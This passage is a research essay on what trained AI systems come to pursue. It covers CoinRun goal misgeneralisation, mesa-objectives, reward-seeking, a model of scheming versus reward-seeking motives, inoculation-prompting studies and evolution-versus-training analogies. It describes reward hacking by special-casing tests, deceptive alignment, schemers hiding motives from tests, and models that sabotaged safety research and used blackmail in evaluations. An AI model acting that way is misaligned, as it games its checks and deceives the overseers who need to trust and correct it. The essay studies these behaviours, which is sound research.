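The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, which is at the right-hand end of every training level. An agent that aims for the coin and an agent that runs right therefore earn the same reward, and more training of the same kind could not have favoured the intended goal. Which goal the agent learned depended on the inductive bias of the network and its training method. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals that use simpler features than the intended goal or that provide feedback more often. Running right seems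 easier to learn than recognising a small object and working out how to reach it.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it, and more variation helped further. The difference in reward was small. Suppose that an agent that runs right and an agent that aims for the coin both always succeed in ordinary levels, but that in the altered levels the first succeeds 55% of the time and the second always does. The first then succeeds in 99.1% of all training levels and the second in 100%. A male dung fly that stops mating six minutes early also loses less than 1% of his rate of gain, and selection seems to do little to correct this. In CoinRun the lost reward may matter more because it is concentrated in a few levels, where the agent that runs right fails almost half the time, and training responds to the outcome of each level.

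The amount of variation needed differs between tasks. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for their agent to find it anywhere in a test level. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region.

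An agent may also keep pursuing something that was useful only under training conditions, much as pigeons can choose badly outside natural conditions. In one of Shah's games, the agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields protected the agent but gave no reward. Agents trained for 25 steps at a time nearly always had monsters around them. In tests lasting 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, so they collected fewer apples than agents trained on longer games. The reward was correct throughout, and the agents had some experience of apples bringing reward when shields did not. Training for 100 steps at a time, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

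### Goals in behaviour and goals inside the system

The CoinRun agents' behaviour could be described as running to the right, but they might instead have been heading for the end wall, because the coin had always been next to it. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The training method also produces a critic, which predicts future reward and helps to train the part of the network that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values when the character was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so they support different conclusions about what the agent valued.

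Langosco and colleagues also proposed a test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. For a given path through a grid, it calculates the probability that an agent trying to reach a particular square would take that path, averaged over the possible squares. It compares this with the probability that a simple device, reacting only to the kind of square in front of it, would take the same path. For artificial paths that led to a goal's old position, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that they were goal-directed. For mostly random paths, it gave 7%. The method needs a list of possible goals and their prior probabilities, which Langosco and colleagues admit is impractical for large environments.

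A path can pass this test without the agent containing anything like a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had already distinguished what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap, for example, is optimised to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't optimise for anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans and scores them against an objective represented inside it. This definition separates three objectives:

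- The base objective is the training objective.
- The mesa-objective is the one that the trained system's own search uses, if it has such a search.
- The behavioural objective is the one that the system appears to pursue.

The CoinRun experiments give good evidence about a behavioural objective, but Langosco and colleagues say the experiments do not demonstrate a mesa-objective. An agent made of reflexes for running and jumping would behave much the same. A behavioural objective is also easy to invent, since even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Attributing one to an agent is useful only when it predicts the agent's behaviour in new conditions, as "run right" did at the permeable wall.

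The distinction matters most for systems that can plan. A planner could find new ways to achieve its mesa-objective in situations that training never covered. It might also score well in training because it has worked out that doing so will serve a different objective later, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

### Reward as reinforcement

One might expect an agent trained on reward to end up pursuing reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this doesn't follow. In the simplest version of the training method Turner has in mind, each weight *w* changes according to

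*w*(new) = *w* + η · *R* · ∂ ln *P*(action) / ∂*w*

Here *P*(action) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and *R* is the reward that followed. A positive reward makes the action more probable in similar situations, and a larger reward makes a larger change. The reward affects how the weights change, but the network doesn't need to receive *R* as an input or represent it.

Turner describes reward as strengthening the computations that led to it. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, this strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to press it.

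Turner also uses human evolution as an example in replying to the objection that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward. The reply is that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reaching red objects just as much as getting reward. By this argument, training in CoinRun favoured at least three goals equally: the coin, the right-hand end and the reward itself.

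This is a good argument against assuming that agents will seek reward, but it does not show that they won't. Turner thought reward-seeking unlikely because an agent would learn to care about its tasks before it knew anything about reward. But language models process a great deal of text about reward and AI before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. The argument also applies mainly to methods that adjust actions directly. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For instance, an agent that plans by predicting the reward from each option searches for reward.

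Reward hacking does not by itself show that an agent seeks reward. The term usually means getting reward in a way the developers did not intend, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. An agent might do this because it seeks reward, because it wants to pass tests, or because training has given it a habit of special-casing tests. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. When Anthropic researchers gave a model opportunities to edit its own reward function, it did so in well under 1% of trials. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer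 worked.

### The behavioural selection model

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model as a way to compare such motives. It treats an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that affect its actions. A pattern has more influence if removing it would change the system's actions more. A motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. Mallen and Shlegeris use this to describe behaviour and do not claim that the network contains separate parts corresponding to motives.

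Mallen and Shlegeris then draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests its code passes with a score from another model. In simplified form, the graph is

actions → test results and score → reward → influence after training → long-term effects

To predict whether a pattern will survive training, one asks how much the actions it favours increase its own influence. Three kinds of motive can do as well as possible:

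- Fitness-seekers pursue influence after training, or something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers pursue a later effect, such as long-term power. They seek reward in training because they need influence afterwards.
- Mixtures combine narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, which together produce the highest reward.

In the table's invented example, 10 of 100 training tasks have faulty tests, which code can pass only by special-casing them. Before releasing the agent, the developers offer it a high reward for doing something clearly harmful.

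| Motive | Tasks passed | Response to the harmful offer | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the developers want | 90 | Refuses | Does what the developers want |
| Get reward | 100 | Accepts | Acts as if someone may still be scoring it |
| Gain long-term power | 100 | Refuses, to avoid discovery | Tries to gain power when it can |
| Write working code, but special-case faulty tests | 100 | Depends on its other motives | Similar to training on familiar tasks |

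The faulty tests count against the intended motive, but training scores can't distinguish between the other three, so which of them the network learns depends on its inductive bias. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to Bayesian inference, in which the odds between two hypotheses change only when the evidence favours one over the other. If a network's inductive bias makes a mixture five times as likely as scheming, and both earn full reward, the mixture is still five times as likely after training.

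It is unclear whether inductive bias favours a general motive, such as seeking reward, or a mixture of narrow ones. A general motive may need fewer weights than a long list of narrow ones. It also works immediately in a new training environment, where a mixture has no suitable motive yet. But narrow habits are quicker to use, because they don't require the system to work out how an action will affect its reward or its future power. Some people argue that schemers are more likely because so many long-term goals would lead to scheming. One commenter pointed out that counting goals can't establish this without evidence about which goals networks tend to learn.

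If the developers retrain or discard every agent that accepts the harmful offer, their test selects against reward-seekers, but a competent schemer still passes. The test is therefore useful for discovering what an agent pursues, but repeatedly using it to choose between agents could favour the ones that hide their motives best.

### Objections to the model

Commenters objected that the model omits reflection. A capable system might examine and revise its own motives, so its final goals could differ greatly from those that training selected. In a later clarification, Mallen agreed that reflection might be the dominant cause of an AI system's motives. Mallen also expects motives to change after release as copies of a system exchange information and build shared memories. The model is therefore best suited to systems that reflect little and share little between copies.

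Another objection was that the first dangerous systems will probably be far from the highest possible reward, so their inductive bias deserves more attention than the list of perfect scorers. The original proposal largely accepts this. Current language models still depend heavily on what they learned from text. Many probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying certain reward hacks, and training can't strengthen an action that the model never tries. In such systems, the intended motive's score of 90 may be enough for it to survive.

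A third commenter pointed out that developers also shape models with written descriptions. Anthropic trains models on documents about their own character, and OpenAI teaches its models a written specification of how to behave. The commenter thought this was the most promising way to influence motives, but that it fit the causal model poorly. Mallen replied that much of this training uses reinforcement learning, and that a causal graph can include any process that makes a pattern more influential. This keeps the causal model general, but it predicts very little until someone specifies the processes and their strengths. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motive is also broad enough to describe any behaviour, just as a behavioural objective can describe whatever a bottle cap does.

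The same commenter doubted that sorting motives this way is useful, since each kind could lead to good or bad behaviour. Mallen answered that schemers are much more dangerous, because reward-seekers will probably behave after release roughly as they did in training. The distinction is useful if it predicts behaviour that training scores don't. So far, the more direct evidence on this comes from experiments that keep the rewarded behaviour the same but change its description during training.

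### The same reward hacks under different instructions

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on coding tasks where cheating was possible. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models learned to hack the tests and then behaved badly in situations unrelated to coding tests. They sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from one narrow behaviour to many kinds of bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". When an instruction during training presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour did not develop. This method, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable remedy the researchers tried.

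Jose and Stastny reproduced the result in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by returning the expected answers directly. The models that learned to hack did so on nearly every problem by the end of training. They then measured misbehaviour across ten components, including whether a model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The hacking models misbehaved more than models that had not learned to hack, unless they were inoculated with an instruction saying that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The inoculated models scored about the same as models that never hacked.

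These results are hard to explain from reward alone, because the hacks earned the same reward with and without the instruction. One possible explanation is that hacking against the developers' wishes strengthens a general tendency to act against them, while hacking with permission doesn't. However, Jose and Stastny report that a replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

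Reinforcement learning also complicates the comparison, because the instruction may change how soon a model starts hacking and so which examples it learns from. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, avoided this by training models to copy fixed answers. One set of answers to programming problems passed the visible test by hard-coding its result and failed on other inputs. Some models saw these answers after an ordinary request, and others after a request for this kind of solution. Given ordinary requests afterwards, the models trained with the explicit request hacked less and gave more correct solutions than the others. With two of the four versions of the explicit request, the model was better at programming than before training, although every training answer was a hack.

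One possible explanation is the size of the training step. When a language model learns to copy an output, each step raises that output's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. If a hack has a probability of 1% after an ordinary request and 90% after a request for a hack, 1 − *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The model can fit the example by following the instruction, so its behaviour without the instruction needs to change less. In support of this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions usually gave better protection if they produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training. But the requests also worked on a model that had ignored them before training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

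The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. In an experiment on excessive agreement with users, Wichers and colleagues found that telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

### Whether framing changes the goal or ties it to a cue

Inoculation might prevent a model from learning a bad motive, or it might only link the motive to the training instruction. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports results that fit the second possibility for reward hacking itself. Two small models hacked on nearly 100% of problems when a particular sentence followed the request, and almost never without it. The models evidently kept the ability and the tendency to hack, but under a narrower condition.

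Part of the effect may come from using any fixed instruction during training, whatever it means, according to work by Riché and Warncke cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). On this account, the model associates its new behaviour with the instruction, so the behaviour weakens when the instruction is absent. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding a particular programming language, worked much worse than instructions requesting hacking, so the meaning also mattered in their experiments. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also reports that sentences resembling the training instruction can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite, and that the protection is only partial in reinforcement learning.

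*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind "contextual triggers". A model that behaves well under an ordinary request may still misbehave when something in its input resembles its training. This matters in practice because Anthropic used one such intervention, inoculation, in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. To find out whether the bad motive is absent or dormant, researchers need to test models with the instruction used in training, with similar sentences that mean something else, and with no instruction. They also need to compare the results with those of models trained with a neutral instruction.

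Jose and Stastny tried to change how the model viewed reward hacking before reinforcement learning, so that it would need no inoculating instruction during it. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view when challenged and approved of its own hacks. They then gave it the same reinforcement learning as the other models, without the instruction.

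The model that had seen the documents became more misaligned than the models that had not. Its four training runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the chance of these four runs having the four highest scores out of nine would be 1 in 126. The documents had already caused some misbehaviour in the blackmail scenario before reinforcement learning, but the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out.

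They suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misbehaviour instead of replacing it. Other documents linked hacking with particular ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. These had the intended effect, and models that later learned to hack expressed those views. In the main experiment, the model's favourable answers about reward hacking before reinforcement learning would have led to the wrong prediction about what it would learn from being rewarded for hacking.

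## Natural selection and gradient descent compared

Writers on AI often use human evolution as evidence about what trained systems will pursue. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how closely natural selection resembles gradient descent. Researchers can't rerun human evolution, but they can retrain a language model with one instruction changed and see how this affects its motives.

### Lande's equation and the gradient step

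In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how fast selection changes the average of a trait. For a single trait it is

Δ*z̄* = *G* · β

Here Δ*z̄* is the change in the trait's population average over one generation. *G* is the additive genetic variance, the variation among individuals due to genes whose effects pass reliably to their offspring. β is the selection gradient, the slope of the best-fit line for relative fitness against the trait. An individual's relative fitness, *W*, is its number of surviving offspring divided by the population's average.

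Suppose the genetic variance *G* in the length of some fish is 0.5 square centimetres, and each extra centimetre raises relative fitness by 0.1. The average length then increases by 0.05 cm per generation. If the fish differ in length only because some ate better than others, *G* is zero and the average stays the same, even if the longer fish have many more offspring.

Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, gives the form for several traits. β becomes a list of slopes, and *G* becomes a table of genetic variances and covariances. Suppose the length and depth of a bird's beak each have a genetic variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8 because many of the same genes affect both. If the slope is 0.2 for length and −0.1 for depth, the changes are

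length: 1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.12

depth: 0.8 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.06

Beaks therefore become deeper, although selection favours shallower ones.

For comparison, the gradient descent step for a weight *w* is

Δ*w* = −η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Both equations multiply a slope by a step size. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that β is also the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness against the average trait. A population therefore moves towards higher mean fitness, much as a network moves towards lower loss. But an engineer chooses η, and the simplest kind of gradient descent uses the same value for every weight. A population's step size depends on its genetic variation, which can be plentiful in one direction and absent in another.

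Lande's equation is an approximation. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* lists the equation's usual assumptions, which include an infinite sexual population, and notes that real populations often fail to change as predicted, or change in the opposite direction, because the trait is correlated with unmeasured traits.

### The Price equation

George Price, who came to evolutionary theory after working as a chemist and a science journalist, found an equation that needs no assumptions about genes:

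Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *z*) + E(*W* · Δ*z*)

The covariance, Cov(*W*, *z*), is positive if individuals with a larger *z* tend to leave more offspring. In E(*W* · Δ*z*), Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. Multiplying by *W* gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

The equation follows from the definition of an average. The offspring of a parent with trait *z* average *z* + Δ*z*, so the new population average is E(*W* · (*z* + Δ*z*)). Subtracting the old average, E(*z*), gives E(*W* · *z*) − E(*z*) + E(*W* · Δ*z*). Because *W* averages 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of *W* and *z*.

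Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, and the other half are 14 cm tall and leave three. Their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. The short plants' offspring are as tall as their parents, but the tall plants' offspring are 1 cm shorter than their parents. The covariance is 1 cm and the other term is −0.75 cm, so the average height should rise by 0.25 cm. Counting the offspring directly gives the same answer, because one plant of 10 cm and three of 13 cm average 12.25 cm, compared with 12 cm before.

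Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses this equation to put evolution and machine learning into a common form:

Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ

| Part | In natural selection | In training a network |
|---|---|---|
| Force, *f* | Slope of fitness against each trait | Slope of performance against each weight |
| Metric, *M* | Variances and covariances of the traits | Step size, which some methods adjust for each weight |
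| Bias, *b* | Changes between parent and offspring | Momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps |
| Noise, ξ | Chance changes | Random choice of training examples |

Frank derives the selection part by replacing fitness in the covariance with a linear prediction of fitness from the trait, which turns Cov(*W*, *z*) into β times the variance of *z*. Lande's equation uses only the inherited part of that variance, whereas Frank's metric uses all of it and includes any failure of inheritance in the bias term.

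Bayes's theorem has the same form. A hypothesis's new probability is its old probability times its relative likelihood, just as a type's new frequency is its old frequency times its relative fitness.

This is a useful way to compare methods, but it can't show that evolution and training produce similar results. Frank says the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* similarly calls the Price equation purely descriptive and notes that chance can inflate its covariance. If lightning happened to kill the tallest plants in a field, the covariance between height and fitness would be negative even though the plants' height didn't cause their deaths.

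### Mutation as a noisy gradient step

A network with a single weight, *w*, and loss *w*² illustrates a more informative link between the two processes. At *w* = 1, the slope of the loss is 2. Each mutation is equally likely to raise or lower the weight by σ. The experimenter keeps every mutation that lowers the loss, and keeps one that raises it by Δ*L* with probability *e*^(−*k*Δ*L*), where a larger *k* makes selection stricter.

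Lowering the weight lowers the loss, so the experimenter always keeps that mutation. Raising it by a small σ raises the loss by about σ times the slope, so the probability of keeping that mutation is about 1 − *k*σ · slope. The average change is therefore

½ · (−σ) + ½ · σ · (1 − *k*σ · slope) = −(*k*σ²/2) · slope

This is a step of gradient descent with η = *k*σ²/2, although nobody calculated a gradient. The table compares the exact average change with this gradient step when *k* is 1.

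| Size of mutation | Average change in the weight | Gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.475 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.0095 | −0.01 |
| 0.01 | −0.0000995 | −0.0001 |

The match is very close for small mutations but poor for large ones. But a mutation of 0.01 moves the weight 100 times as far as the average change, so any single run deviates considerably from the average path.

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved this result for networks with any number of weights. They also trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave. Averaged over 1,000 runs of mutation and selection, its weights changed much as they did under gradient descent. The same was true of a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. In another experiment, they used a rule that sometimes accepted harmful mutations. Single runs looked little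 like gradient descent, but their average still followed it.

The two methods move in the same average direction but aren't equally efficient. If the experimenter rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average progress in the direction of steepest descent is about 0.4σ per mutation tried. A mutation that changes all 7,489 weights typically moves the network about 87σ, so progress is less than 0.5% of that distance. With a billion weights, it would be about 0.001%.

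Whitelam and colleagues infer that networks trained by selection on small mutations will generalise in the same way as networks trained by gradient descent. If so, the two methods have much the same inductive bias when they act on the same weights. The proof covers one network at a time, with a fixed loss, and does not extend to populations that exchange genes. It also assumes that mutations change the weights directly, which is not how evolution shapes a brain.

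### Differences that affect the explanation

A loss function is usually chosen before training and stays the same throughout. Fitness depends on the surroundings, including other members of the population, which is why a wasp population can reach a stable sex ratio that doesn't maximise average fitness. Soot from factories made dark peppered moths fitter than light ones in parts of England, and cleaner air later reversed the advantage. A program that learns a game by playing against itself also faces changing opponents, but the definition of a win stays the same.

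Selection also depends on relative fitness, whereas a population's survival depends on how many offspring it leaves. Kopp and Matuszewski use this difference to explain how a population can keep adapting and still die out. Suppose the best value of a trait moves by 0.1 units per generation, *G* is 0.5, and mean fitness follows a bell curve around the best value, with a variance of 20. The selection gradient is then the distance to the best value divided by 20. The population falls 4 units behind before it evolves fast enough to keep up, which lowers its mean fitness by about a third. If selection is stronger and the variance is 10, the lag is 2 units and mean fitness falls by 18%. Both populations evolve at the same speed, but the first is closer to extinction.

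Evolution also shapes brains indirectly. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) puts the number of adjustable connections in a human brain at over 100 trillion. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits. That is less than one bit for every 16,000 connections, too little to specify the strength of each one. Selection can change how a brain grows, how it learns and what it finds rewarding, but much of the rest depends on experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the loss.

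Other features of evolution have only partial counterparts in training:

- **Drift** is change in gene frequencies by chance. In a population of 50 animals, a variant that makes up half the copies of a gene and has no effect on fitness typically shifts by about 5 percentage points in a generation. In a population of 5,000, it shifts by about 0.5. The random choice of training examples also adds noise, but an engineer can reduce it by using larger batches.
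- **Recombination** shuffles genes between generations, so selection can test a variant in many combinations. Ordinary gradient descent has no direct equivalent. Some genes also spread at the organism's expense. In mice, a group of genes called the t haplotype disables sperm that lack it, and so spreads even though it harms its carriers. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce the same loss.
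- **Development** comes between genes and behaviour, and can change what a mutation does. A change to a network's weight affects its calculations immediately.

The most important practical difference is that researchers can repeat training with one factor changed, such as the output required of a network trained to navigate. Biologists can run similar evolution experiments with flies, but they have only one history of human evolution to study.

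### Evolution and learning as blind fitting

Hasson and colleagues think the similarities matter more than these differences. They class both brains and artificial networks as "direct-fit" models, which adjust huge numbers of parameters to fit huge numbers of examples without being given the underlying rules. They compare this to evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without foresight. In their view, people mistake the results of both processes for products of elegant design principles.

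Their main distinction is between interpolation, handling new cases that lie among the training examples, and extrapolation, handling cases outside the examples' range. A flexible curve fitted to thousands of points along a parabola will predict new points between them very well, but its predictions may be badly wrong beyond the last point. Someone who knew the parabola's formula could also predict the points beyond the last one.

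Hasson and colleagues give the example of FaceNet, a network with 140 million weights trained on 200 million photographs of 8 million people. It recognises new people almost perfectly. They say it would struggle with East Asian faces if its training photographs included none, and they predict that it would behave more like a person if it trained on about 5,000 people, roughly the number of faces a human knows. On this account, an explanation of the network's behaviour has to include its training examples as well as its objective.

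This fits the evidence on faces and helps explain why animals and networks make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. But blind training can produce a general method, as it did in the small transformers trained on many regression tasks. So we can't infer from the blindness of a process whether its product has learned a rule or a large collection of examples.

### The argument from human evolution

The best-known attempt to learn about AI from evolution concerns human goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give it a central place in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument can be set out as follows:

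1. Natural selection shaped humans for reproductive success. (The usual technical term is inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts the help that individuals give to relatives who share their genes.)
2. Humans do not pursue reproductive success for its own sake. They want things that used to lead to it, such as sex and rich food, and many use contraception to have sex without having children.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the relevant way, because both keep whatever scores well without specifying what the resulting system should want.
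4. Therefore, an AI trained on an objective may come to want something else, and the difference may become obvious only when it meets new conditions or gains new abilities.

The conclusion of a stronger version is that an advanced AI probably will want something else, and that the difference will be disastrous. That conclusion needs further premises about how large the difference will be and how much power the AI will have. The two versions are easy to confuse, and several of the objections work much better against the stronger one.

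### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, mainly rejects the third premise. He argues that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by shaping a learning process and a set of rewards from which each person developed values through experience. He therefore thinks the development of a person's values in one lifetime is a much closer match for training than evolution is, since both processes adjust the system that does the thinking. It also provides billions of examples to study, while human evolution provides only one.

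Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. None of them could value it, so they didn't vary in how much they valued it, and selection had nothing to act on. In Lande's terms, *G* was zero. But a modern language model can explain its developers' aims in detail, so training could in principle strengthen a tendency to pursue them.

This is a good reason not to use contraception to estimate how often training will fail. But people can understand an aim without having it. Most educated adults now understand genetic fitness and still don't try to maximise it. A defender of the argument can also point out that Pope's preferred comparison supports the weaker conclusion. As Pope accepts, people do not simply maximise the rewards that shaped them. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed someone they loved.

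### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI, rejects the first premise. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not the thing selected for. If someone breeds moths to be pale, the gene variant for paleness might rise from 60% to 67.5% of the population in one generation. The variant has high fitness, but the breeder was selecting for paleness. In nature the favoured traits keep changing, so there was never a single goal for humans to acquire.

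Sotala argues that humans still have most of the desires that selection favoured, including the desire for children. In a 2022 survey, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. People also limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Sotala suggests that an AI trained consistently on one objective might keep to it more reliably than humans kept to a changing mixture of objectives.

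Biologists have a use for the language Sotala criticises. *The purpose of adaptation* says that selection leads organisms to maximise fitness in the sense that this will appear to be their purpose, even if they don't achieve it perfectly. The dung fly calculations use fitness in this way. But Sotala is right that such calculations don't imply that selection was trying to give flies, or people, a desire for fitness.

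The reassurance about AI is less convincing. A constant objective removes one source of divergence, but the agents in CoinRun learned the wrong goal even though their reward never changed.

One defender replied to Sotala that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. The same commenter added that a man could have hundreds of children with little effort by donating sperm, but hardly any men try to. Sotala answered that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured using them. This explains the behaviour well, but with it Sotala concedes the defenders' main point that desires formed under old conditions may not lead to the same success under new ones.

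Another defender argued that old desires can produce very new behaviour. Curiosity, compassion and fear of death are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox once they understood disease. An AI could similarly keep the motives it had in training and act on them in ways nobody had tested. Sotala replied that our ancestors would still have recognised the motive, and accepted the weaker version of the argument but rejected the stronger one. The defender thought the weaker version was enough to justify concern.

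### Selective breeding

Other critics prefer to compare training with selective breeding. Breeders choose the animals' surroundings and decide which behaviour to reward, much as developers choose training data and objectives. Dogs are an encouraging example. Compared with wolves, they have lower levels of a stress hormone and a stronger hormonal response to human faces, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

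Selective breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection is, because a breeder chooses what to select for. But it understates how precisely training can change a system, since breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear. Breeders, like developers, can also select only for what they notice. A dog's good behaviour in a house doesn't show how it would behave with much greater abilities. One supporter of the analogy admits that extremely intelligent dogs might prefer ideal owners they had created to actual humans.

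### What the human case can show

Humans are good evidence that an optimisation process can produce a capable planner that does not aim at what the process favoured. Anyone who claims that strong optimisation always instils its own criterion as a goal has to explain this case. The evidence holds whether or not evolution itself has goals, since it requires only a measure of success and a system that wants something else.

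We can't infer from the human case how likely the same outcome is in AI. It is a single example, and it differs from training in at least two ways that probably made divergence more likely: genes shaped the brain only indirectly, and our ancestors had no concept of fitness. It is also unclear how badly humans have diverged. There are over eight billion of us, partly because of the same curiosity and ambition that sometimes compete with having children.

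Contraception may also be too recent to show where selection will lead. As an invented example, suppose the desire for children has an inherited variance of 0.2 out of a total of 1, and each extra unit of desire raises relative fitness by 0.3. By Lande's equation, the average desire would rise by 0.06 units per generation. A rise of one unit would take about 17 generations, or more than 400 years, but effective contraceptive pills have existed for less than a century. Culture could easily change faster than this. The comparable question for an AI is whether developers keep training it after its conditions change, and do so before its mistakes become serious.

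Some critics think the comparison is no longer useful because researchers can now study trained systems directly. One commenter replied that the underlying argument doesn't depend on evolution, since a low loss alone isn't enough to predict what a system will do in new conditions. The commenter is right, and CoinRun is better evidence for this than contraception because the experimenters could move the coin and retrain the agents.

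Researchers could test Pope's objection in a similar way. They could evolve simulated agents whose genes control only how they learn and what they find rewarding, and train the weights of other agents directly on the same measure of success. Then they could change the environment so that something the agents had learned to seek no longer led to success, as contraception separated sex from reproduction. If the evolved agents did much worse than the trained ones, this would support Pope's claim that evolution is a poor guide to training. If both groups did equally badly, human evolution would be more relevant than Pope allows.
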